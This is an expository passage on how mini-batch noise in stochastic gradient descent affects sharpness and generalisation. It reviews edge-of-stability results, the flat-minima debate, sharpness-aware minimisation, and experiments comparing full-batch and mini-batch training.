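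Andreyev and Beneventano tested whether Batch Sharpness limits training by changing the batch size and learning rate partway through. When they reduced the batch size, the loss spiked, and Batch Sharpness then returned to 2/η. If full-batch sharpness were the limit, this change should have had no effect, because it was already below the threshold. Increasing the batch size or lowering the learning rate let the full-batch sharpness rise again. The experiments covered several networks, but only on image classification, and mostly with the squared loss and constant learning rates.

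They also distinguish two kinds of oscillation. SGD with a constant learning rate jitters even in flat regions because its batches differ, and a larger learning rate makes this jitter bigger without destabilising training. At the edge, by contrast, the steps overshoot because the curvature is too high, and a larger learning rate moves the weights to a different region.

### How noise lowers the sharpness

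Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the full-batch sharpness stays below 2/η. As in full-batch training, the swings have to be large enough to offset progressive sharpening. Without noise, they shrink when the curvature is below 2/η and stay the same size only at 2/η. The noise in each batch pushes the weights further along the top eigenvector, which can sustain swings of the same size at a lower curvature.

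Let α be the rate of progressive sharpening, β the squared length of the sharpness gradient at right angles to the top eigenvector, and σᵤ² the variance of the batch gradient along that eigenvector. The sharpness changes on average by η(α − βx²/2) per step, so it is steady when the average of x² is 2α/β. If the sharpness is below the threshold by a small amount ΔS, each step multiplies x² by about 1 − 2ηΔS, and the noise adds η²σᵤ². These two effects balance when

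ΔS = ηβσᵤ² / (4α)

Halving the batch size roughly doubles the noise variance, so a sharpness of 190 with a threshold of 200 should fall to 180 if α and β stay the same.

Liao and colleagues report that the formula agrees well with measurements on networks trained on CIFAR-10. But their proof assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, and often several are. Andreyev and Beneventano found no simple power law relating the gap to the batch size. This does not necessarily contradict the formula, since α and β depend on the path training took.

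It is less clear whether only the amount of noise matters. The formula depends on the noise only through its variance along one direction, so artificial noise with the same variance should lower the sharpness equally. In Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments, full-batch training with added Gaussian noise did not reproduce SGD's low plateau, but randomly reweighting the examples did. They argue that the noise has to vary the curvature as well as the gradient, as real batches do. However, *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) reports that the sharpness fluctuated below 2/η in experiments with noise added to the gradient. With mini-batches, it settled at a level that depended on the batch size.

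*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (2026) considers several high-curvature directions together. SGD's gradients often point largely along the top few eigenvectors of the Hessian, but earlier work had shown that the part of each update along these directions makes no meaningful progress in reducing the loss. The 2026 paper argues that this part mainly affects the sharpness. Averaging the gradient over the fluctuations leaves a correction that lowers the top eigenvalues, much like the third term in the expansion above. Adding this correction to full-batch gradient descent made its sharpness follow SGD's more closely. This result does not settle whether lower sharpness also improves test accuracy.

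### A preference for small fluctuations

The noise in SGD depends on the weights. For the squared loss, it shrinks with the prediction errors and vanishes at an interpolating solution. Mini-batch SGD can therefore settle at zero loss, unlike gradient descent with a fixed amount of added noise. The noise also tends to be larger in directions of high curvature. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) finds that the noise variance grows roughly in proportion to the curvature for the squared loss, and faster for the cross-entropy.

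If wrong or inconsistent labels prevent an exact fit, some noise remains at every minimum. The modified loss then favours the minima where the batch gradients vary least. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, show that in a deep linear network these need not be the flattest minima. They use the modified loss to find which minimum SGD selects, and measure flatness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

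A small case shows how the two can differ. One input, with an average square of 1, reaches a hidden neuron through a weight a, and the neuron feeds two outputs through weights b₁ and b₂. The first output should equal the input and the second should be zero, so ab₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. Random label errors have variance s₁ in the first output and s₂ in the second. At a minimum, the eigenvalues sum to

2a² + b₁²

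and the average squared gradient on a single example is

(s₁ + s₂)a² + s₁b₁²

If s₁ = s₂, the second expression is s₁ times the first, so SGD selects the flattest minimum, where the eigenvalues sum to about 2.8. If s₁ = 0.01 and s₂ = 0.99, the gradient varies least at a² = 0.1 and b₁² = 10, where the eigenvalues sum to 10.2. The errors in the second output disturb b₂ in proportion to a, so SGD shrinks a, and b₁ has to grow to compensate.

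Noise in SGD can make solutions sharper instead of flatter. Xu and colleagues prove that SGD can end at arbitrarily sharp minima if the label noise is uneven enough. More uneven noise also led to sharper solutions in the nonlinear networks they trained, including transformers. In their solvable model, full-batch training does not favour sharp minima, and switching to it stopped the rise in sharpness.

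### Sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks

Noise can influence the choice of solution even when the model ends up fitting every example. Diagonal linear networks show this most clearly. A diagonal linear network gives each input xᵢ its own pair of weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and adds up the results without mixing the inputs in between:

prediction = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + …

It computes the same functions as a linear model with weights wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, but it learns differently. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ, then with very small steps wᵢ changes at the rate

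−gᵢ √(Δᵢ² + 4wᵢ²), where Δᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

The imbalance Δᵢ stays constant under gradient flow. If Δᵢ is large, the square root is nearly constant and the network learns like an ordinary linear model, which favours a small Euclidean norm. If it is tiny, the network learns like the earlier model with squared weights, which favours solutions with few large weights.

In the earlier example with inputs (3, 1) and target 10, suppose both products start at zero and the two imbalances are equal. Gradient flow then takes the products to about (3, 1) if the imbalances are 100, (3.17, 0.48) if they are 1, and (3.32, 0.03) if they are 0.01.

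As in the two-weight network, each finite step reduces the imbalance Δᵢ, multiplying it by 1 − η²gᵢ², where gᵢ is now the slope on the current batch. In full-batch training, the slopes of different examples partly cancel, so gᵢ can be small long before the network fits every example. Slopes cancel less in a mini-batch, so gᵢ stays larger. SGD therefore shrinks the imbalance further, as if it had started from smaller weights, until the errors vanish.

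Scott Pesme and others proved in 2021 that a continuous-time model of SGD on diagonal linear networks is biased towards sparser solutions than gradient flow is, as Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*.

### Noise in fully connected linear networks

Corlouer and colleagues found a smaller role for noise in deep linear networks whose layers mix the inputs. As in matrix factorisation, full-batch training from small weights learns the target's singular values from largest to smallest, plateauing near a saddle point before each one. They modelled SGD as a continuous process with weight-dependent noise and found that it learns the values in the same order. In their runs, SGD took longer than full-batch training to learn each value.

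When the labels are correct, the noise affecting a singular value peaks before the network has fully learned it, then fades to zero. At first the weights are too small for the noise to have much effect on their product, and at the end there is no error left to cause noise. SGD settles on the same value as gradient flow, though it keeps fluctuating around that value if some labels are wrong.

The analysis assumes that the layers' weights stay balanced and aligned with the target, but the qualitative results also held in experiments without these assumptions. These results do not conflict with the one for diagonal networks. Corlouer and colleagues draw new examples for every batch, and their inputs vary equally in all directions, so only one linear function has the lowest possible loss. The diagonal networks have too few examples to determine the function, and the noise can affect which one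 the network learns.

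## Whether flat minima explain generalisation

Large steps and small batches usually lead SGD to flatter minima. This would help to explain why SGD generalises well if networks at flat minima predict new data better than networks at sharp ones. In the usual argument, the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. Suppose the training loss near a minimum is ½cw², where c is the curvature, and the loss on new data has the same shape but is lowest at w = 0.1. A network at the training minimum, w = 0, then has a loss of 0.005c on new data. This is 0.01 in a flat minimum with c = 2, but 1 in a sharp one with c = 200.

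Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made a related argument in 1997. In a flat minimum, rounding the weights hardly changes the loss, so fewer digits are enough to describe the network. According to minimum description length theory, models with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better.

### Large batches and sharp minima

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving. They used batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, and repeated each experiment from five random starting points. To measure sharpness, they searched for the largest rise in the training loss when each weight w could move by at most 0.001(|w| + 1). The table gives this rise as a percentage of one plus the loss at the minimum.

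| Data and network | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT (speech), fully connected | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
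| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy in all six cases, although average training accuracy was always above 98%. But the increase in sharpness did not predict how much test accuracy fell. Sharpness rose 167-fold on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, but only ninefold in the shallow CIFAR-100 network, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

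In another experiment, Keskar and colleagues started with small batches and then switched to large ones. After enough small-batch epochs, large-batch training ended at a flat minimum with good test accuracy. If they switched too early, it ended at a sharp minimum and accuracy did not improve. They concluded that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins.

Their own results also show that accuracy can recover while the minimum stays sharp. When they randomly shifted, rotated and flipped the training images, the deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% accuracy with large batches and 63.1% with small ones, but the sharpness of the large-batch solution was still 271. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) addressed the accuracy gap by training for longer.

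### Rescaling changes sharpness but not predictions

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection. A network with one ReLU neuron computes v·ReLU(wx), and can be trained to output 1 for the input 1. For any positive a, ReLU(awx) equals a·ReLU(wx), so multiplying w by a and dividing v by a leaves the output unchanged for every input.

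With half the squared error as the loss, the sharpness of a solution is again w² + v². This is 2 for the weights (1, 1), about 100 for (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 for (100, 0.01). All three networks compute the same function, so they generalise equally well. In larger two-layer networks, this rescaling divides the curvature within the first layer by a² and multiplies the curvature within the second by a². Dinh and colleagues proved that the rescaling can make any minimum with a non-zero Hessian arbitrarily sharp.

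The argument about a shifted loss works only if the shift is about as large at sharp minima as at flat ones, and in this example it isn't. Suppose the correct output on new data is 1.1, so the best weights now satisfy wv = 1.1. The nearest such weights are about 0.07 from (1, 1), but only 0.01 from (10, 0.1), where the curvature is higher. The smaller shift offsets the higher curvature, so the loss on new data is 0.005 at both points.

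Measuring the volume of a minimum does not avoid the problem. The region where wv lies between 0.9 and 1.1 gets narrower as w grows, but its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the low-loss region around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero.

These results show that a sharp minimum need not generalise badly. But Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) point out in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* that SGD would probably not reach such artificially rescaled weights. Sharpness could still predict generalisation among the networks that training produces.

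### Measures that rescaling does not affect

Jungmin Kwon and others proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021. It measures how much the loss rises when each weight moves in proportion to its own size. If both weights in the example grow by 10%, their product rises from 1 to 1.21 and the loss from 0 to 0.022, whether they start at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this measure on larger models. They found neither a correlation between flatness and generalisation nor a weaker pattern in which at least the flattest models generalise well. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Where it was negative, flatter models tended to make more mistakes. Among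 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation was at most 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

They also studied versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The flatter versions did worse on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of images. Larger learning rates led to flatter solutions but also changed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset.

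Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same data augmentation. The correlation became weak or negative when Andriushchenko and colleagues pooled networks with different augmentation.

They doubt that any one measure of sharpness could work for all data, and illustrate this with diagonal linear networks. In a simplified case with suitably scaled perturbations, the average rise in the loss depends on the sum of the absolute values of the products uᵢvᵢ, and the worst rise depends on the largest of them. A solution with products (10/3, 0) has a smaller sum than one with (3, 1) but a larger maximum, so it is flatter by the average measure and sharper by the worst-case one. The sum is a better guide to generalisation if only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better if many do.

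### When the flattest solutions memorise

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and others developed, looks for flat minima directly. It is designed to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. At a minimum with loss L and sharpness S, the highest loss within a distance ρ is about L + ½ρ²S, so SAM should favour flat minima. It often improves test accuracy, but every step needs two gradient computations.

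*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) examines whether flatness explains this success. Wen, Li and Ma trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples with the squared loss. Each input was a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The results depended on details of the architecture.

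| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise in experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| With bias terms and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In a network without bias terms, low sharpness limits the size of the weights. Wen and colleagues used this to prove that, with enough training examples, the flattest networks that fit them exactly have a test error at most proportional to the number of network inputs divided by the number of examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

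Bias terms make it possible to memorise without losing flatness. A neuron whose weights equal one training example and whose bias is −29 outputs 30 − 29 = 1 on that example. Any other input differs in at least one entry, which lowers the weighted sum from 30 to 28 or less, so the ReLU outputs zero. A network with one such neuron per example can fit all 100 training examples and output zero for the remaining billion or so possible inputs. Another network is correct on every input with only four neurons, one for each combination of the first two entries.

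These two networks can be equally flat because the Hessian depends only on the training examples. At an exact fit, the sum of its eigenvalues is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient. In both networks, exactly one neuron is active on each example. If it outputs h, its outgoing weight has to be 1/h or −1/h, and the squared length of the gradient is

h² + 31/h²

The 31 comes from the 30 inputs and the bias. Rescaling the neurons in either network can lower this expression to about 11.1, the lowest value any exact fit can have.

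In the experiments with bias terms, SAM found flatter solutions than full-batch gradient descent with weight decay, but they generalised much worse. With simplified layer normalisation, which divides the hidden neurons' outputs by their combined length, SAM instead found solutions that generalised almost perfectly, even though memorising networks were still among the flattest. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to these solutions, and Wen and colleagues do not know what it was.

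### Sharper minima from more data

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compares a network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images with one trained on only 60 of them. Both networks fit those 60 images, so the paper measures the flatness of both on the loss for those images.

They measured flatness as the volume of the region around the weights in which this loss stays below 0.1. They moved the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each part of the network, and recorded the distance r at which the loss reached 0.1. For a network with n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ. Even with only 1,000 weights, increasing r by 1% makes the volume about 21,000 times as large. The longest of the 500 distances therefore largely determines the estimate, but the same trends appeared with only 50 directions.

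The networks trained on 60 images had larger volumes than those trained on 60,000 but lower test accuracy (67.5% compared with 97.7%). Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, with a test accuracy of 23.0% after training on 50 images and 75.5% after training on all 50,000.

The second group of networks had also learned from far more images, so sharpness may not be why they did better. When Fan and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, small batches and SAM led to larger volumes and higher test accuracy. Adding wrongly labelled images to the training set generally led to smaller volumes and poor generalisation. Fan and colleagues suggest that most sharp minima generalise poorly, but that a few generalise better than any flat minimum that training finds on a small dataset. On this view, gradient descent seldom finds these good sharp minima because they are small. Adding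 data shrinks the bad flat minima more than the good sharp ones, so the good ones become relatively large.

### Comparisons in which flatness predicts generalisation

Flatness predicts generalisation best among image classifiers that share an architecture, training set and augmentation but differ in settings such as the batch size. Even then it can fail, as it did for the vision transformers that Andriushchenko and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

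Sharpness predicts generalisation better when researchers combine it with a second measure and look further from the minimum. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, considered pairs of trained networks in which one was flatter and less complex than the other. They counted how often the flatter, less complex network had the larger gap between test loss and training loss, an error that random guessing would make half the time.

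For an 18-layer residual network without batch normalisation (a method of standardising the signals inside a network), they first measured complexity by the length of the weight vector. Predictions based on the curvature at the minimum were wrong in 49.5% of pairs. Predictions based on how much the loss rose after random changes to each weight, typically of half its size, were wrong in 3.4%. Across four architectures, 29.9% of predictions using the length of the weight vector were wrong. Replacing it with the size of the networks' outputs on a fixed set of examples reduced this to 2.1%. Even the combination of output size and the rise in loss after random changes was wrong in about 31% of pairs for a wide residual network without batch normalisation.

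These figures concern the gap in loss, which can grow while accuracy improves, as it did in Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run. Output size partly measures confidence, so it may predict the gap in loss better than it predicts accuracy.

Theory covers even fewer cases. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), generalisation bounds based on the flatness of the minima that SGD can settle in exist only for a few settings, such as two-layer ReLU networks and diagonal networks, and these bounds are still sensitive to rescaling.

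### Experiments that change the sharpness

No experiment has isolated low sharpness as a cause of better generalisation. The batch size or learning rate could affect sharpness and test accuracy separately, which would produce a correlation even if sharpness had no effect on accuracy.

Kaur and colleagues lowered the sharpness of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, always training to 99% accuracy. With batches of 100, larger learning rates and stronger SAM reduced sharpness and improved test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, both changes still reduced sharpness, but larger learning rates stopped improving accuracy beyond a certain point, and stronger SAM could lower it. Some small-batch runs had much higher test accuracy than large-batch runs with similar sharpness. Batch normalisation improved accuracy at large learning rates without consistently lowering sharpness.

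*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it begins to generalise. Small transformers learned to add numbers modulo 97 or 113 from 30% of the possible pairs, using full-batch training. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, although their solutions were by far the flattest. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, most of which also used SAM, 99% generalised despite ending at sharper minima. Adding SAM to weight decay cut the epochs needed to generalise to as little as a quarter, and the computation to about half, because SAM needs two gradients per step. Fan and colleagues also found that volumes shrank steadily as networks learned modular arithmetic and began to generalise.

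Some of the flatness in the runs with SAM alone may come from the classifier's confidence. The curvature of the logistic loss with respect to the output falls from about 0.0066 when y f(x) is 5 to about 0.000045 when it is 10. Cross-entropy behaves similarly, so a classifier can make its loss flatter just by enlarging its outputs, and little prevents this without weight decay.

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) uses grokking to reach a different conclusion. It uses relative flatness, which combines the curvature in the last layer with the size of that layer's weights. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reports that networks generalised much later when a penalty kept them away from flat solutions.

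Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In one of Harwani's settings, runs with weight decay were on average about 26 times as sharp as runs without regularisation, but they were flatter on the relative measure (9.2 compared with 48.0, where lower means flatter). Runs with a weak form of SAM and no weight decay scored 8.8 on the relative measure but never generalised. Low relative sharpness was therefore not enough for generalisation either, though it could still be necessary.

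## Experiments that remove or vary mini-batch noise

If mini-batch noise helps SGD generalise well, test accuracy should fall when researchers reduce the noise and keep everything else the same. Large batches often lower test accuracy, as in Keskar and colleagues' six comparisons. But batch size also affects other parts of training, so it is hard to change the noise alone.

### What else changes with the batch size

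Over 200 epochs of CIFAR-10, training with batches of 128 makes about 78,000 updates, while training with batches of 4,096 makes only about 2,400. Making 78,000 updates with the larger batches takes 6,400 epochs, and so 32 times as much computation. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020) therefore distinguishes three ways of comparing batch sizes: training for equal numbers of epochs, training for equal numbers of updates, and training for as long as test accuracy keeps improving.

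The best learning rate also depends on the batch size. If the gradient on one example has variance s², the average over a batch of B examples has variance s²/B, and an update with learning rate η adds noise of variance η²s²/B to the weights. Going through N examples takes N/B updates. Together they move the weights by about ηN/B times the gradient and add noise of variance

N s² (η/B)²

Both amounts depend only on the ratio η/B, so doubling the learning rate along with the batch size changes little. This rule fails when the learning rate gets close to the stability threshold. In a wide residual network that Smith and colleagues trained without momentum, the best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size until the batch size reached about 512, then stayed the same.

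Batch normalisation is a further complication because it uses averages over the current batch, so the output for one training image depends on the other images in that batch.

A large-batch run can therefore have low test accuracy because it has made too little progress in training, rather than because its solution generalises badly. The training loss helps to tell these cases apart. If two runs fit the training data equally well but one does worse on the test set, that one generalises less well.

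### Giving large batches as many updates

In *Train longer, generalize better*, researchers removed these differences one at a time. In the comparisons below, the large batches had 4,096 images and the small ones had 128, or 256 for the wide residual network. The researchers first multiplied the large-batch learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the batch sizes. Next they computed the averages for batch normalisation over groups of 128 images within each large batch, which they called ghost batch normalisation. Finally, they gave the large-batch run as many updates as the small-batch run. Each column of validation accuracies below includes the changes to its left.

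| Network and data | Small batches | Large batches | Higher learning rate | Ghost normalisation | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44-layer residual, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

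The researchers attributed the gap to the small number of updates, not to the batch size. However, their large-batch runs were still noisy, because the noise in one update has a variance proportional to η²/B, which the square-root rule keeps constant. The experiment shows that small batches are unnecessary, but it doesn't show what happens without noise.

Smith and colleagues then tested much larger batches. They gave every run 9,765 updates, searched for the best learning rate at each batch size, and always computed batch normalisation over groups of 64 images. The learning rates below include the tenfold effect of momentum.

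| Batch size | Passes through the data | Best learning rate | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 4 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 8 | 0.107 | 94.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 8 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 16 | 0.025 | 94.7% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 4 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 32 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 32 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

As the batch size rose from 2,048 to 16,384, the training loss fell by two thirds but test accuracy fell by 2.4 points, so slow optimisation cannot explain the lower accuracy. At 4,096, the large-batch size used in the CIFAR comparisons in *Train longer, generalize better*, accuracy was only 0.2 points below its peak, so the two sets of results agree there.

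Smith and colleagues conclude that mini-batch noise can improve generalisation. Training with their largest batches also involved many more passes through the data, which could have caused overfitting, but they found that stopping earlier did not help at a batch size of 16,384. However, accuracy does not follow their own measure of the noise, the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B). Compared with a batch size of 2,048, η/B was an eighth as large at 8,192 and accuracy was 0.3 points lower, while at 16,384 η/B was half as large but accuracy was 2.4 points lower. The theory behind the ratio assumes learning rates well below the stability threshold, so instability at very high learning rates may partly explain the lower accuracy at 16,384.

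Smith and colleagues also trained with batches of 64 for between 50 and 6,400 epochs. As training got longer, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the rate that gave the highest test accuracy fell only by a factor of two. When they tuned the initial and final rates separately, a high rate was useful early in training and a low one at the end. They take this as evidence for an ideal amount of noise early on. But large steps also change which solution full-batch gradient descent reaches, so a high learning rate could help without any noise. They limit their conclusions to the architectures and the type of learning-rate schedule they tested.

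### Full-batch training that matches SGD

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed mini-batch noise completely in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and computed every gradient on all 50,000 images. With the settings that work well for SGD, the network reached a validation accuracy of 75.42%, compared with 95.70% when trained with SGD. They then changed the training procedure in stages. All the runs below used random cropping and flipping of the images.

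| Training procedure | Updates | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, similar settings | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54% |
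| Penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68% |

The new schedule raised the learning rate slowly over the first 400 updates. Clipping shortened any gradient longer than 0.25 to that length without changing its direction, which limited how far one update could move the weights when training became unstable. The penalty applied to the squared length of batch gradients, as in SGD's modified loss. Geiping and colleagues computed it over fixed blocks of 128 images, and later 32, and never reshuffled them.

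Most of the 20.3-point gap between full-batch training and SGD came from poor optimisation. The first full-batch run had hardly fitted the data, and longer training and clipping recovered 18.4 points while bringing the training loss down to SGD's level. Because the training losses then matched, the remaining 1.9 points were a difference in generalisation, which the penalty and higher learning rate removed. Adding the same penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as one would expect if SGD already has the penalty's effect.

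Random cropping and flipping still left some randomness in training, so Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained on the fixed set of 500,000. Full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy, and SGD on the same images reached 95.20%. With only the original 50,000 images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% with a better learning rate. Fully deterministic computation, which removes small rounding differences between runs on graphics processors, gave almost the same accuracy.

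Without further tuning, the full-batch method also matched or beat SGD in two deeper residual networks and a DenseNet, another convolutional network. In a VGG network it came within about half a percentage point of SGD. Other ways of replacing the noise failed. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient gave 61% or 79% accuracy, depending on the type of noise. Replacing clipping with sharpness-aware minimisation gave an average of 69%, with large differences between runs.

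Full-batch training made 39 times fewer updates than SGD but ten times as many passes through the data. The penalty also requires a second gradient computation for each block. One experiment took 16 to 32 hours of GPU time, or ten times that on the enlarged dataset. Geiping and colleagues do not recommend the method for practical use.

These results are a counterexample to the claim that image classifiers need mini-batch noise to generalise as well as they do under SGD. They rule out theories in which good generalisation depends entirely on random sampling. They do not show that noise has no effect in ordinary training without the penalty, because SGD and the full-batch method could reach the same accuracy for different reasons. Nor do they show that implicit regularisation is unimportant, since the penalty imitates SGD's average effect and was needed for the last two points of accuracy.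 The architecture and most of the settings also came from years of tuning with SGD.

### Training in a single pass

All of these experiments reused the same images hundreds of times. In a single pass, every batch is new, and the gradient on it is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on new data. Let z be a random example and define the loss on new data as

F(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)]

The weights wₜ depend only on earlier examples, so the next example zₜ is independent of them. Averaging over everything zₜ could have been gives

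E[∇ℓ(wₜ; zₜ)] = ∇F(wₜ)

This equation fails on a second pass because the weights have already adapted to zₜ. Suppose a model is estimating the average of some numbers, the true average is 0, and the loss on each number z is ½(w − z)². If w starts at 0, the first number is 2, and the learning rate is 1, then w moves to 2. A fresh number would now give a gradient of 2 on average, which is the true slope of F. Reusing the 2 gives a gradient of 0, as if w were already correct.

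Fitting and generalising therefore coincide in a single pass, but noise could still lead training to a better or worse region of the loss landscape. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested this with a residual network trained on five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, a newer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and a 124-million-parameter language model trained on web text. The ImageNet runs only approximated a single pass because they used ten epochs of randomly altered images.

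They compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps. When training reused a small subset of the data, large batches led at first but then levelled off at a worse test loss than small ones. In a single pass, larger batches were consistently better, but those runs also used more new data as well as having less noise. The noise may therefore have some benefit that is too small to make up for training on less data.

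Vyas and colleagues also changed the batch size partway through training. When they switched the language model from 64 to 512 sequences per batch, its loss dropped sharply and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start. With the synthetic images, they compared the class probabilities assigned by different networks. Soon after the switch, the network's predictions were about as close to those of a network trained with large batches throughout as the predictions of two such large-batch networks were to each other. This suggests that noise had slowed the run without leading it to a different kind of solution. Weight decay did improve results in single-pass training, so regularisation can still help there even though noise did not.

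### Why noise cannot help in least squares

For a quadratic loss, Vyas and colleagues proved that noise of constant size only does harm. The gradient of ½cw² is cw, so if the noise averages to zero, the average of w over many runs follows exactly the path of noiseless gradient descent. The average loss is

½c × (average of w)² + ½c × (variance of w)

The first term is the noiseless loss, and the second is never negative.

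Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, proved a similar result for SGD that uses one example at a time and makes several passes over the data. They studied least squares with many weights and many examples, under conditions that common types of random data satisfy. SGD's loss on new data equals gradient flow's loss plus a non-negative amount due to noise. If gradient flow overfits, so does SGD. The added loss disappears if the learning rate shrinks to zero slowly enough or if the model fits every training example, and it is usually small when the training loss is small.

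In this setting, SGD's benefit is speed. If every input has length 1, SGD with a learning rate of 1 eventually shrinks the excess training loss by a factor of at least e^(λ/2) per pass, where λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian of the summed loss. Full-batch gradient descent needs a learning rate below 2/M, where M is the largest eigenvalue, so without momentum its factor per pass is at best about e^(4λ/M). With M = 100, SGD's guaranteed exponent is about 12 times as large. Paquette and colleagues call this effect implicit conditioning. They calculate that it favours SGD on many image datasets, but full-batch gradient descent with momentum is faster on some problems.

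They stress that their proof does not cover non-convex problems. In diagonal linear networks, noise changes the balance between pairs of weights and leads to sparser solutions, but an ordinary linear model has no such pairs.

### A stability bound for a few passes

When training makes more than one pass, the training loss can fall much lower than the loss on new data. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved a limit on this gap. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets of n examples that differ in only one, and any example z, the expected losses of the two trained models on z differ by at most ε. The expectation is over the method's random choices. The average gap between training loss and loss on new data is then at most ε, because replacing a training example would hardly change the model's loss on it.

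Suppose the loss on each example is convex, its gradient is never longer than G, and the learning rate is at most 2 divided by the largest curvature. Now run SGD on both training sets, using one example at a time and the same random choices. An update on a shared example cannot push the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n, an update uses the example that differs, which can separate them by at most another 2ηG. After T updates this gives

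ε ≤ (2G²/n) (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

With a constant learning rate η and k passes, T is kn, and the bound becomes 2G²ηk. It grows with the number of passes but does not depend on the number of weights. If G is 1, n is 50,000 and η is 1/√n, the gap is at most 0.009 after one pass and 0.045 after five. Full-batch gradient descent satisfies the same bound if its learning rates have the same sum, because the differing example contributes 1/n of every gradient. The guarantee in the convex case therefore comes from taking few or small steps, not from noise.

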